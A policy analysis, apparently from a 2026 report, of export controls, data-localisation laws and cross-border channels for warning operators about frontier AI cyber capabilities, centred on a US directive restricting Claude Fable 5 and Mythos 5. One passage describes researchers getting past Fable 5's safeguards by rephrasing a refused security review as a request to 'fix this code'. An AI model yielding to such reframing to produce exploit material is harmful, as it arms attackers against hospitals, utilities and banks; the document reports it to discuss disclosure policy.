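The Commerce Department's export-control bureau published a draft of the American version in May 2015. Exporters would have needed a licence for every country except Canada, and the bureau planned to refuse most applications for tools that included zero-days. It said describing a flaw would not need a licence, but teaching someone to build an exploit might.

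Security companies replied that a useful report does both. Published information was exempt, so a researcher could legally post an exploit publicly but might need a licence to send it privately to a German manufacturer. This would have penalised coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Google said it might need tens of thousands of licences, partly because its engineers worked in many countries. Japan had already adopted the controls, and HP dropped its sponsorship of a Tokyo hacking contest that autumn because the rules were so hard to interpret.

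The bureau received more than 260 comments and shelved the draft, and in 2016 the US government went back to Wassenaar to renegotiate. Katie Moussouris, whose company Luta Security helps organisations handle reports of flaws, was one of the technical experts on the American side. She writes in the company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the 2013 wording had accidentally put flaw reports and incident response under export controls.

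The members amended the list in December 2017. The controls on know-how no longer apply to "vulnerability disclosure", which means reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it or for coordinating the fix. They also no longer apply to "cyber incident response", which means exchanging the information needed to deal with an attack. The members narrowed the controls on tools as well.

The American rule, which took effect in March 2022, controls hacking tools but lets companies send them to most countries without a licence, unless they have reason to know that someone will use them on a system without its owner's permission. The rule is stricter about exports to the governments of countries that concern the United States. For example, an American company would generally need a licence to send a listed tool to Egypt's national CERT, but it could tell the CERT about a flaw that the CERT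 was helping to fix.

| Kind of notice | Did the 2013 controls cover it? | Does an exemption cover it now? |
|---|---|---|
| Capability warning | No, since it does not explain how to build an exploit | None needed |
| Vulnerability warning | Sometimes, if it explains the exploit | Yes, if the recipient fixes the flaw or coordinates the fix |
| Notice of an intrusion | Sometimes, if it explains the attacker's methods | Yes, as incident response |
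| Early access to a model | Probably not, since the model is general-purpose | None written for it |

The second row leaves some doubt about operators, because the 2017 wording best fits a software maker or a CERT. A hospital that only switches off an affected feature is probably also "conducting" a remedy, but a cautious lawyer might want that confirmed.

It is less clear how export controls apply to detailed test results. If a developer told foreign CERTs how its testers had got a model to write working exploits, it would be sharing a general method rather than reporting a flaw, so the disclosure exemption might not apply. The American rules do not restrict published information, such as the main points of a capability warning posted on a developer's website.

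Early access has the weakest protection. A model trained for many purposes is not "specially designed" to produce intrusion software, so it is probably not on the export control list, but its output may still be controlled. Just Security has pointed out that frontier models can probably generate technical information restricted under export rules written for a known sender and recipient.

### The directive of 12 June 2026

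Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Three days later, it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before it gave either model to a foreign national anywhere in the world. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own staff. According to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which reprints a Bloomberg report, Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties and did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

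Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. It warns that the controls could also reach any product that quietly passes user requests to such a model. A foreign water utility that had never dealt with Anthropic could therefore lose a security tool that its supplier had built on Fable 5.

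Lutnick used what the regulations call an "is informed" letter rather than the Wassenaar list. Such a letter privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular item. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the provision he cited concerns military intelligence users in a few countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, whereas his order covered all foreigners. That provision also overrides nearly all licence exceptions, including the one for cybersecurity, so the defensive exemptions negotiated over years did not help any foreign defenders that weekend.

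It is also unclear whether using a model counts as an export. Someone who sends a prompt from Lyon receives an answer but not the model's parameters or code, and the bureau has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. Commerce could reply that foreign laboratories can copy much of a model's ability by training their own models on its answers. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Alan Rozenshtein (2026) found the government's authority plausible and the facts unclear. One company sued on 23 June, but Commerce lifted the requirement a week later, which removed most of the urgency.

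### What set it off

The government acted after Amazon researchers reported a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic showed their paper to Moussouris, who read it. The researchers gave the models code containing known or deliberately planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security issues but complied when asked to "fix this code". The researchers then turned its output by hand into scripts that tested the fixes. Moussouris argues that fixing code and testing the fix is ordinary defensive work, and that removing this ability would make the model worse at that work.

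Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) similarly reports that several weaker models found the same flaws as Fable 5. In one case Fable 5 had also written a demonstration of an attack, and every model Anthropic tried could reproduce it, including the small Haiku 4.5.

Anthropic was defending its product, and Moussouris got the paper from Anthropic. Amazon, on the other side, is an investor in Anthropic and had little to gain from exaggerating. *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* (Bracy) quotes a senior official who told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". But some of the officials involved later considered the paper misleading, according to a New York Times report cited in *The Anthropic episode* (Christakis, 2026).

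The government may have had other reasons. Defence Industry Europe's *U.S. limits access to advanced Anthropic AI models*, drawing on The Economist, reports that the government's tests of Mythos had alarmed officials before the directive. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the letter was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. He added that such letters did not need review by other departments, according to S&P Global (2026). Commerce has not published that evaluation.

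### What foreign defenders lost

Some users had the models for only a few days before losing access. Al Carns, a British MP and former armed forces minister, said that British hospitals had been piloting "the most advanced AI model on the planet" when a foreign government switched it off. Downing Street asked for an exemption, and a source told the Telegraph that the White House had said there was "zero chance" (The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*). ENISA learned that the offer to give it access to Mythos no longer stood.

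Some organisations kept access to the older Mythos Preview. Two American companies, Cisco and the industrial security firm Dragos, confirmed this to Bloomberg, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*. Anthropic did not explain how it decided who kept the model.

Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, doubts that the US government meant to single out its allies. By his account, officials first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models for everyone, and export control was the only legal tool they could use immediately. Because export controls separate people by nationality, the order applied to a French engineer protecting a power grid but not to an American criminal.

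The order restricted the models but not what people could say about them. Anthropic published a statement the same evening, and it could still have written to every national CERT about the bypass. The US government could also have told its allies what worried it, and Christakis counts the lack of notice to them among the faults of the process. Foreign operators had just lost a tool for finding flaws in their own systems. If officials believed that attackers could now get Mythos-level help from a product on general sale, those operators needed a warning more than usual that weekend.

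### The staged return

In an open letter to Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, security executives and experts asked the government to lift the controls and to assess AI risks openly in future. Nearly 80 had signed when Bracy wrote about it, and SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* soon reported more than 100. The signatories wrote that Anthropic's models were good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good", and that Chinese open-weight models were only months behind.

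On 18 June two Democratic and two Republican members of the House sent Lutnick twelve questions, including whether other models on the market had the same ability and what Anthropic would have to do to get the controls lifted (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026)).

| Date (2026) | Decision | Who could use the models |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models | Fable 5: the public; Mythos 5: a small number of Glasswing partners |
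| 12 June | Commerce requires a licence for all foreigners | Nobody; some partners keep Mythos Preview |
| 26 June | Commerce approves a list of organisations | Mythos 5: more than 100 American institutions, including their foreign staff |
| 30 June | Commerce ends the licence requirement | Fable 5 still off; Mythos 5 unchanged |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 | Fable 5: the public; Mythos 5: approved American organisations, with foreign partners waiting |

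The count of American institutions comes from Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time" in the letter of 26 June, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). A bank in Frankfurt could use Fable 5 again on 1 July, but its access to Mythos 5 still depended on talks between Anthropic and the US government.

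Fable 5 returned with a new filter that Anthropic trained, which blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic concedes that the filter also stops more harmless coding requests, which it passes to a weaker model. Moussouris objects in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that most organisations will never qualify for Mythos, so the filtered model is the best they can get. Nearly every hospital and water works outside the United States is in this position.

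Anthropic also promised to tell "appropriate government counterparts" quickly about serious bypasses and patterns of misuse, and to show its threat reports to government partners before publishing them. It listed these promises under partnership with the US government and made no such promise to foreign CERTs. The episode therefore strengthened Washington's early warning, while other countries had to wait for the reports to be published.

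### Do controls buy time?

Supporters of the controls think a government that learns of a hole in a model's safeguards should shut the model down before discussing the details, even if defenders lose it too. They argue that a few weeks can matter a great deal because an intruder needs hours to do damage. A hospital may need months to replace old machines, so losing a scanning tool for 18 days hardly changes its schedule, but a single successful break-in during those days could close its wards.

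The argument holds only if attackers have no comparable model to use, and in June they had one. GPT-5.5, which had matched the first Mythos Preview in AISI's network test, was on general sale with its own safeguards. Moussouris writes that adversaries carried on with GPT-5.5 and other models. If she is right, the ban delayed attackers by about the time it takes to open another account, while careful defenders spent days checking which of their products used Fable 5.

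A longer control on a model with no rival would be a better test. GPT-6.2 Astra might have had no rival for a while after its release. But the control would work only until someone published an open-weight model of similar strength. The Wassenaar list exempts software in the public domain, so its controls could not cover that model. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* cites reports that the best Chinese models already do most of what Fable 5 does.

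Semafor reported that officials were also concerned about a Mythos partner with links to China, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company. That concern justifies removing that partner, but not cutting off hospitals in Britain.

Operators abroad probably lost more from access becoming unreliable than from losing Fable 5 itself, since few could have come to depend on it in three days. An operator that plans its defences around early access now has to allow for losing that access overnight, and a developer that wants to offer it has to allow for a government letter stopping it. Kessler told the committee that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that shutting out allies and foreign testing institutes also weakens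 the evidence and trust that governments would need in a shared crisis.

In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of strong encryption but let Americans use it freely, so software companies shipped weaker versions abroad. Web servers kept supporting the weak versions for years, and in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could trick modern browsers into using them, which put Americans at risk too. The case for controlling a model like Mythos is stronger, because it can be used to attack, whereas encryption only protects. But the encryption controls left foreign users with weaker defences long after the reason for them had gone, and controls on models could do the same.

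### Laws that keep security data at home

Export controls limit what leaves the developer's country, but the operator's country may also have data-localisation laws. These require companies to store certain data inside the country or meet conditions before sending it abroad, usually to protect privacy or keep the data within reach of local authorities.

The security records used to trace intruders are full of usernames, email addresses and IP addresses (the numbers that identify machines on a network), which the law in many places treats as personal information. Cross-Border Data Forum's *AI Such as Mythos Preview Raises the Urgency of Cross-Border Flows* describes a model of attack detection in which halving the number of sensors more than doubled the average time needed to notice an attack. One of the people behind the model was an executive at CrowdStrike, which has an interest in the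 result because it sells detection based on data from many countries. It is still plausible that fewer sensors slow detection, since someone who can see data from ten countries can more easily spot an attacker who tries the same trick in all of them.

The laws affect the four kinds of warning differently. A capability warning contains no personal data, and a vulnerability warning rarely does. An intrusion warning often does, because it is much more useful if it names the account the intruder is using. The laws also affect data that operators send out. For example, a Kenyan bank may have to send its own logs abroad before anyone can tell it whether an attack on a Brazilian bank has reached it too.

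Early access is affected most, because a hosted model runs in the developer's data centres and the operator has to send its code and records there. Since 2018, for example, India's central bank has required payment companies to store payment data only in India. They may process it abroad but must delete the foreign copy within a day. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to study attempts to get round the safeguards, so an Indian payment company that gave the model its transaction logs would probably break the rule. The company could still submit code that contained no payment data, or ask for a version of the model that runs in India, though developers may be reluctant to provide one.

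The Cross-Border Data Forum article proposes that regulators create an explicit safe harbour for sharing security data among "aligned defenders", which would exclude countries regarded as adversaries. An exception could cover more countries if it allowed sharing only the details a victim needs to find an intruder, such as the account name and the address the attack came from, and required the recipient to delete them afterwards.

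### What would settle it

A written exemption for defensive warnings would remove most of the legal doubt. It could state that capability warnings need no licence, and that notices of flaws and intrusions may go to operators as well as to makers and CERTs. The Commerce Department could add this to its regulations without waiting for Wassenaar, where any change needs the consent of every member, including Russia. The earlier fix took from 2013 to 2017 at Wassenaar and until 2022 in American law. After a similar delay, attackers would be using models several generations newer.

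The exemption would have to bind the government when it sends an "is informed" letter, or it would fail the way the 2022 exception did. For early access, Commerce's letter of 26 June is close to a template. It exempted a list of named organisations and their foreign employees from the licence requirement. Commerce could keep a standing list that includes national CERTs, foreign testing institutes and vetted operators, and promise them a few days' notice before removing anyone, unless the organisation being removed had leaked the model.

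Commerce, Anthropic and OpenAI hold records that could show whether the June controls delayed attackers. Commerce could publish the evaluation that Kessler mentioned, along with weaker models' results on the same requests. Anthropic and OpenAI could check whether accounts that had tried to misuse Fable 5 before 12 June turned up on other services that week. Eighteen days is too short to show up in AISI's estimates of how far open-weight models lag, which have a range of three months. If Commerce imposes a longer control on a future model, researchers could compare how long rivals took to match it with how long they took to match models that stayed on sale. They would also need to count the flaws that foreign defenders left unfixed while they waited.

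## What financial authorities already share across borders

Even if export rules allowed all kinds of warnings, someone would still have to deliver them to operators abroad. Bank supervisors have shared bad news across borders for fifty years, since the failure of Bankhaus Herstatt, a small German bank. On 26 June 1974, officials closed the bank in Cologne after its trading partners had paid it Deutsche marks but before it had paid them dollars in New York, where it was still morning. Central banks responded by setting up the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which agreed in 1975 how to divide responsibility for banks that operate in several countries.

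Under the Committee's principles, the home supervisor, in the country where a bank has its headquarters, should share information in good time with host supervisors, in the countries where the bank has branches. European governments wanted something close to this over Claude Mythos, with the home authority warning other countries about a danger inside a company it oversees before the danger reached them. The principles are not law, but a host supervisor that receives too little information can restrict the bank's branch or refuse it a licence.

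Most large financial centres have their own banks and also host foreign ones, so a supervisor who shares information can expect some in return. Frontier AI has no such balance. Kenya, for example, uses foreign models but develops none, so it has little to offer Washington in exchange for a warning.

### Why supervisors care about foreign banks

Banks pay each other through shared systems. In February 2025 a fault involving no attacker stopped the euro area's main payment system for much of a working day. *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector* (Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues, 2026), a note by IMF staff, cites the outage as a case where a technical failure spilled into core markets.

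Banks also share suppliers. In January 2023 criminals locked computers at ION, an Irish-based company whose software processes derivatives trades. The attack disrupted 42 customers in Europe and the United States, and American regulators had to postpone a weekly market report because firms could not send their data. AI developers may also become shared suppliers. Crisanto and colleagues warn that a disruption at one provider, or a single policy decision about it, can spread across firms and countries.

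Fear can spread between banks that have no technical link. In March 2023 customers withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank in a day, and ten days later the Swiss government arranged the sale of Credit Suisse, which had been weak for years and could not survive the panic. A cyberattack could also start a run. *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Risk Register describes a worst case in which attackers overwrite the data of financial institutions. Restoring the systems could take years, and many customers might stop trusting their balances and withdraw their money.

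These links give supervisors a selfish reason to warn each other, though a weaker one when the threat is to small banks. In the mildest of three hypothetical scenarios from the ESRB, criminals use frontier models to attack smaller banks and companies that hold cryptocurrency. One bank fails and several crypto companies lose nearly everything, but the wider system keeps working. A similar failure in Nairobi might do little harm in Frankfurt, so supervisors there would have less reason of their own to send a warning.

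### The channels and what they carry

In April 2025, the Financial Stability Board published a common format for incident reports, the Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE). Before that, a bank working in ten countries might have to describe the same attack in ten different ways. FIRE gives authorities one set of fields covering who is reporting, what happened, how bad the effects are and how the incident ended. It doesn't specify who must report or how quickly. Each authority chooses whether to adopt it, because the Board cannot bind its members. A warning about a model's capabilities would leave most of the fields blank, because no incident would have occurred yet.

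The EU has the strictest deadlines. Under its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), in force since January 2025, a financial firm must report a major incident within four hours of classifying it as major, and no later than 24 hours after noticing it. The EU's supervisory authorities then alert their counterparts in any other member state the incident may affect. Under DORA, reporting a serious cyber threat that has not yet caused an incident is voluntary.

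DORA requires most firms to keep a register of their technology suppliers. An authority that learned of a flaw in one supplier's product could use these registers to work out which banks to tell. The ESRB points out that some firms are exempt and that the registers may miss suppliers further down the chain, including open-source components.

The G7 Cyber Expert Group brings together finance ministries, central banks and supervisors from the seven countries and the EU. It advises ministers and central bank governors, and it "encourages" governments to act but cannot require them to (G7 Cyber Expert Group, 2025). In 2026 it rehearsed a large cyber attack hitting all the G7 countries at once, following a similar exercise in 2024. *G7 2026 Cross Border Coordination Exercise (CBCE) Press Release* (G7 Cyber Expert Group, 2026) describes sessions on response, recovery and crisis communication. The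 authorities also adopted a plan to hold such exercises more often.

The exercise ended on 18 May, but the authorities did not announce it until July. Tiff Macklem, governor of the Bank of Canada (2026), said then that "countries can't address cyberthreats in isolation." The published scenario starts with the attack, so the participants practised responding once banks were in trouble, but not handling an AI company's advance warning to one of them.

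Private firms run the widest channel. American banks founded the Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center (FS-ISAC) in 1999, after a presidential directive asked critical industries to pool what they knew about threats. It now has members in more than 70 countries. A bank that sees a new attack can report it, anonymously if it likes, and FS-ISAC's analysts pass the report to other members, often the same day. Members may share anything useful, including threats that have not yet caused harm, so FS-ISAC could already circulate a warning about a model's capabilities if a developer sent it one. But membership costs money, and a small bank needs staff who can act on the alerts.

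In January 2015, thieves used fraudulent messages on Swift, the payment message network, to take about $12 million from Banco del Austro in Ecuador. The bank did not tell Swift, which first heard of the theft more than a year later from a Reuters reporter. By then, other thieves had used a similar method to steal $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank. Swift responded by making security controls compulsory for its customers and began sending them details of attacks. It could do this without a treaty because every customer had a contract with it.

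| Channel | Members | Trigger | Speed | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIRE | Any authority that adopts it | An operational incident, such as a cyber attack | Each authority sets its own deadline | No |
| DORA | Financial firms and supervisors in the EU | A major incident; serious threats if a firm chooses | 4 hours after classifying it, at most 24 after noticing it | Yes for incidents, no for threats |
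| G7 Cyber Expert Group | Financial authorities of the G7 and the EU | A major cross-border incident; policy work | No published deadline | No |
| FS-ISAC | Paying firms in more than 70 countries | Anything a member thinks others should know | Often the same day | No |
| Swift | More than 11,000 institutions in over 200 countries | An attack on a customer's Swift connection | Promptly | By contract |

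AI developers can probably learn the most from Swift. It reaches banks in countries that no G7 committee covers, and it has authority over them because they need its network. It has also belonged to Project Glasswing since June 2026, so it may hear of a dangerous model before most central banks do. Whether it could tell its customers would depend on the terms Anthropic set.

### What the authorities proposed in 2026

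After Mythos, financial authorities made a run of proposals about frontier models. Most concern how banks should prepare.

| Date (2026) | Source | Proposal | Notice before release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 May | G7 finance ministers and central bank governors | Strengthen information exchange | Not specified |
| June | IMF staff | Limit how far an intruder can spread, recover faster, automate defence, work with companies | No, preparation |
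| 17 June | G7 leaders | Cyber Expert Group to share more information and identify best practices | Not specified |
| July | ESRB | Coordinated action at EU level; possible use of the AI Act | No, mainly preparation |
| 31 August | Andrew Bailey, to the G20 | Safe release of models worldwide; stronger recovery and suppliers | Concerns release, but sets no duty to notify |
| 15 October | G7 finance ministers and governors | Joint exercises on AI-driven attacks | No, preparation |
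| 20 October | G7 digital ministers | Common approach to information on risks and incidents; safety measures before release | Closest, but no duty to notify |

At a press conference, Japan's finance minister tied the May agreement to Mythos, according to Mondo Visione's *Discussions On The Second Day Of The G7 Finance Ministers* (2026). The agreement came a day after the cyber exercise ended, and four weeks later the G7 leaders handed the task to the Cyber Expert Group. The G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026), which Egypt, Kenya and South Korea endorsed, also encourages cybersecurity agencies to talk to other G7 bodies. Neither the May agreement nor the leaders' decision mentions a developer's release date.

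Adrian and colleagues at the IMF put preparation first because, they argue, limiting access to a few powerful tools will not be enough as capabilities spread. Banks therefore need defences that hold once an attacker is inside their systems. They also describe oversight of frontier developers as largely voluntary and led by the companies themselves, and say this is no substitute for coordinated international oversight. That criticism could support a duty to warn, but the note's main recommendations are for the financial sector.

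In the August letter, Bailey wrote that frontier AI risks "will not respect national borders", according to Fitzgerald (2026), in *New AI models pose risk to global financial system*. He thought "safe and responsible model release and deployment on a global basis" should be a priority, according to Euronews' *New AI models pose growing threat to the global economy, Bailey warns* (2026). Telling foreign authorities early could be part of a responsible release. But the summary published by the Financial Stability Board (2026) does not mention such notice, and says only that the Board is considering what it can do within its mandate. Bailey's requests to banks were much more specific, and included rebuilding critical systems and data from bare hardware (Regulation Tomorrow, 2026).

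Bailey had asked for action on releases in his letter to the G20 ministers, who met in North Carolina on 31 August and 1 September. They backed investment in AI and called only in general terms for responsible innovation and financial stability, according to CADE's *G20 supports digital innovation while calling for stronger safeguards* (2026).

The October statement on AI security came from the G7 digital ministers' meeting, not from financial authorities. The ministers discussed steps that developers could take at every stage, including before a model goes on the market, according to *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026). They wanted a common approach to sharing information on "risks" as well as incidents, and a capability warning is information about a risk. They also raised the option of a high-level group to connect the G7's separate channels for digital policy, cybersecurity,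 finance and foreign affairs during serious, fast-moving developments in frontier AI. They did not decide to create the group, and they expected developers to cooperate voluntarily.

### Countries outside the core groups

Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea were invited to that October meeting, but only for its other topic, protecting young people online. The session on AI security was for the G7 and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

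The Financial Stability Board reaches further. It says its members come from 24 countries and jurisdictions, including China, and that it consults about 70 others through six regional groups. Kenya, for example, belongs to the group for sub-Saharan Africa. Roughly a hundred countries belong to neither the Board nor a regional group, and the regional groups are a poor way to deliver an alert because they meet only once or twice a year.

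Adrian and colleagues argue that poorer countries are exposed through the same cloud services and software as rich ones but have fewer people to defend them. Their banks also rely more on custom programs from small vendors, who can be slow to issue patches. Custom programs offer some protection because AI is less effective against software it has rarely seen. That protection may not last, since an attacker with a copy of the program can give it to the model.

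The IMF may be better placed to pass on warnings. It has about 190 member countries, reviews their financial systems and trains their supervisors. It could send a developer's notice to every member's central bank on the same day. Its staff propose practical guidance and training for poorer countries, which would help them use the notice.

### Power grids and hospitals

Electricity operators have at least as strong a reason as banks to warn their neighbours, because a fault can cross a border in seconds. On 4 November 2006 the German grid company E.ON Netz switched off a high-voltage line over the river Ems to let a cruise ship pass. It did this about three hours earlier than first planned and told neighbouring operators late. Other lines overloaded, the European grid split into three parts, and about 15 million households lost power, some as far away as Spain.

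Binding rules require North American power companies to report a serious cyber incident within an hour of identifying it, both to the US government and to the Electricity Information Sharing and Analysis Center (E-ISAC), which serves the continent's grid. They must report attempted attacks on important systems by the end of the next day. The EU is phasing in a similar code, with a four-hour deadline, for electricity that crosses its internal borders. Both regimes largely cover utilities whose grids are physically connected. Neither covers a utility in Kenya, though it may run the same controllers as one in Texas.

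Hospitals depend on each other less than banks do. When WannaCry shut English wards in 2017, ambulances went to other English hospitals, and patients in other countries were not put at risk as a result. Hospitals share risk across borders through common software, such as the DHIS2 health database that dozens of countries use. The EU's NIS2 directive requires hospitals to send an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours, and national authorities to tell other affected member states. Health-ISAC, a private counterpart of FS-ISAC, shares alerts worldwide, but a district hospital with one computer technician is unlikely to join.

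| Sector and channel | Members | Trigger | Speed | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power, North America (E-ISAC) | Grid companies, mostly in the US and Canada | A serious cyber incident or attempt | 1 hour; next day for attempts | Yes, by reliability standards |
| Power, EU code | Important electricity companies in the EU | A serious cyber attack | 4 hours | Yes, phasing in |
| Hospitals, EU (NIS2) | Medium-sized and large health providers | A significant incident | 24 hours, fuller report in 72 | Yes |
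| Hospitals, worldwide (Health-ISAC) | Health companies that pay to join | Anything a member thinks useful | Often the same day | No |

Cybersecurity agencies could connect the sectors, since they deal with banks, power grids and hospitals. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), where the seven countries' agencies meet, discussed the resilience of critical infrastructure in Paris on 27 May. Its remit suits a cross-sector warning better than the Cyber Expert Group's, but its core members are the same seven countries.

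Finance is therefore ahead of the power sector in reach and practice, though the power sector has tighter deadlines. Sharing worked for banks partly because a foreign counterpart's failure could hurt them and partly because Swift could impose conditions on everyone. Water works and hospitals rarely have such counterparts, and few sectors have a company like Swift. In those sectors, a legal duty would have to provide more of the incentive to share that self-interest gives banks.

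### A trial warning

Colliander's *AI-attacker mot banker ökar* (2026) reports that G7 finance ministers and central bank governors agreed on joint crisis exercises in Bangkok in October, though EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026) notes that they have set no date. The exercises would test how well authorities spot threats, exchange information and coordinate, and private banks may take part, according to InternetUA's *Країни G7 проведуть спільні навчання для захисту фінансової системи від кібератак* (2026).

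The organisers could start the scenario 30 days before the attack. An American developer would tell the US Treasury that its next model can take over a bank's network. Observers would then record when a named bank in each G7 country received the warning and how it responded. The organisers should also include a few banks outside the G7, for example in Kenya and Egypt, and send the same notice to a power company and a hospital in each country through the national CERT.

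Reliability matters more than speed in the relay. If a notice passes through four offices and each takes two working days, it arrives after eight working days, leaving more than half of the 30 days. But if each office passes it on only nine times out of ten, about a third of the banks never receive it (0.9⁴ is about 66%). Having the developer notify every central bank and CERT directly would remove most of those steps.

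If the Treasury kept the notice to itself, other countries would need a right to be told, because better forms and contact lists would not help. If banks heard in days and hospitals in weeks, the delay would be inside each country, and governments could fix it without negotiating with each other. If the news reached everyone in time but only the banks acted on it, the other sectors would lack supervisors who can order them to act, as England's hospitals did in 2017.

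EU supervisors could now publish how many voluntary threat reports firms have sent under DORA, compared with compulsory incident reports. A substantial number of threat reports would suggest that companies will share a danger before it does damage, even without an obligation. If there were almost none after nearly two years in a closely supervised banking market, it would be hard to expect AI developers to volunteer warnings.

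## Whether rival states would warn each other

Bank supervisors share bad news mainly with counterparts they trust. The leading developers of frontier models are in the United States and China, which trust each other very little, so some of the most important warnings would have to pass between rivals. Whether a rival would send one depends largely on the kind of danger.

### A Chinese lab is about to publish a model as strong as Mythos

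Suppose a lab in Hangzhou plans to publish an open-weight model next month that can break into networks as well as Claude Mythos can. Such a model would not be unusual if open-weight developers keep trailing closed ones by some months. Once it was published, neither the lab nor the Chinese government could withdraw it.

On either view of who owes warnings, the lab and the Chinese government would owe this warning to every country. A useful notice would give the publication date, the test results and an estimate of how easily users could remove the safeguards. China's rules don't seem to require such a notice. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) found in *Beyond the Binary* that China's 2023 measures on generative AI cover both open and closed models but deal mostly with content control, intellectual property and users' rights. They also found no common standard in any country for deciding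 when a model is safe to publish, so one company can release a model that another would hold back.

The Chinese government would have a selfish reason to warn at least its own operators, because Chinese hospitals run Linux too and a criminal in any country could use the model to attack them. A notice sent to thousands of Chinese operators would soon reach foreign ones.

The lab would probably announce the model on the day it published it. With advance notice, Washington would learn that its limits on chip sales had not held Chinese developers back, and would have a month to press the websites that host such models to refuse this one. The Commerce Department tightened the limits again in November 2026, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that week that America's technological lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military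 AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

Without a warning, American agencies would lose less than other countries would. They have known since April what a model of this strength can do, so they would be missing only the release date. A CERT in Nairobi that has never had access to such a model wouldn't know what it can do or when it would be released.

### An American model can break the software that Chinese utilities run

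Chinese utilities run much of the same software as utilities elsewhere. If an American developer finds a flaw in Windows or in a German controller, it tells the maker, and Chinese utilities get the patch when everyone else does. Flaws in Chinese equipment are harder to handle, because the developer has to tell the maker to get them fixed, and the maker must then tell the Chinese government.

Since September 2021, companies that supply network products in China have had to report any security flaw they find in them to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours. A flaw in a pump controller is unlikely to be patched that fast, so the ministry would have details of it while it could still be exploited. Researchers at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, reported in 2023 that the ministry shares such reports with other bodies, including an office of the Ministry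 of State Security, China's main civilian spy agency. If utilities in Pakistan or Kenya had bought the same controller, Chinese intelligence could know how to break into their systems before the utilities could protect them.

The same regulation restricts warnings going the other way. It forbids anyone to give details of an unpublished flaw to a foreign organisation other than the product's maker. A Chinese lab whose model found a flaw in an American controller could therefore tell the manufacturer, but not the American utilities that use the controller or the US cyber agency, CISA. The regulation doesn't mention capability warnings, so a Chinese lab could probably send one legally.

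Companies know that Beijing cares about the reporting rule. On 24 November 2021 a security engineer at Alibaba's cloud division privately told the Apache Software Foundation about a flaw in Log4j, a free component that a vast number of programs use to keep activity records. Attackers could take over a machine by getting it to record a single line of text. The flaw, soon known as Log4Shell, became public on 9 December, and the ministry learned of it that day from someone other than Alibaba. The ministry then suspended Alibaba Cloud from its threat-sharing partnership for six months.

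Alibaba had followed coordinated vulnerability disclosure, and the resulting patch protected both American and Chinese operators. The penalty was mild, but it gives any Chinese firm that finds a vulnerability like Log4Shell a reason to report it to the ministry first.

Chinese manufacturers could be just as suspicious of an American report. The NSA helped design Gold Eagle, the American clearing house for flaws, so a manufacturer in Hangzhou might assume that American spies had read the report first. Joining Gold Eagle is voluntary, which makes it legally very different from the Chinese rule, but the manufacturer might not see it that way.

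An American developer could limit the damage by telling the Chinese maker everything about the flaw and telling China's national CERT only how to block the attack, for example by closing one network port. It would still owe the CERT a warning about the model's capabilities. Anthropic's announcement of 7 April was public, so in that sense Chinese utilities have already had such a warning.

### A state keeps the capability for itself

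A government that learns a model can break into a rival's power grid might decide to use that capability and warn no one, even though it knows the most about the threat.

In the United States, officials use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose a software flaw or keep it secret. The White House published the rules in November 2017. An agency that finds or buys a zero-day submits it to a board that includes intelligence, defence, commercial and diplomatic departments. The board compares the harm attackers could do if they also found the flaw with what American agencies would lose if it were fixed. Disclosure is the default, and the board reviews undisclosed flaws every year. The government disclosed 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year and did not publish how many it kept secret.

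As a middle course, the rules also let officials tell selected organisations how to protect themselves without revealing the flaw, or share the flaw with allied governments in secret. The protective advice comes close to a capability warning, and nothing stops officials from sending it to a rival. But the process covers only flaws in products, so nobody is obliged to bring a model before the board, even one that finds thousands of flaws.

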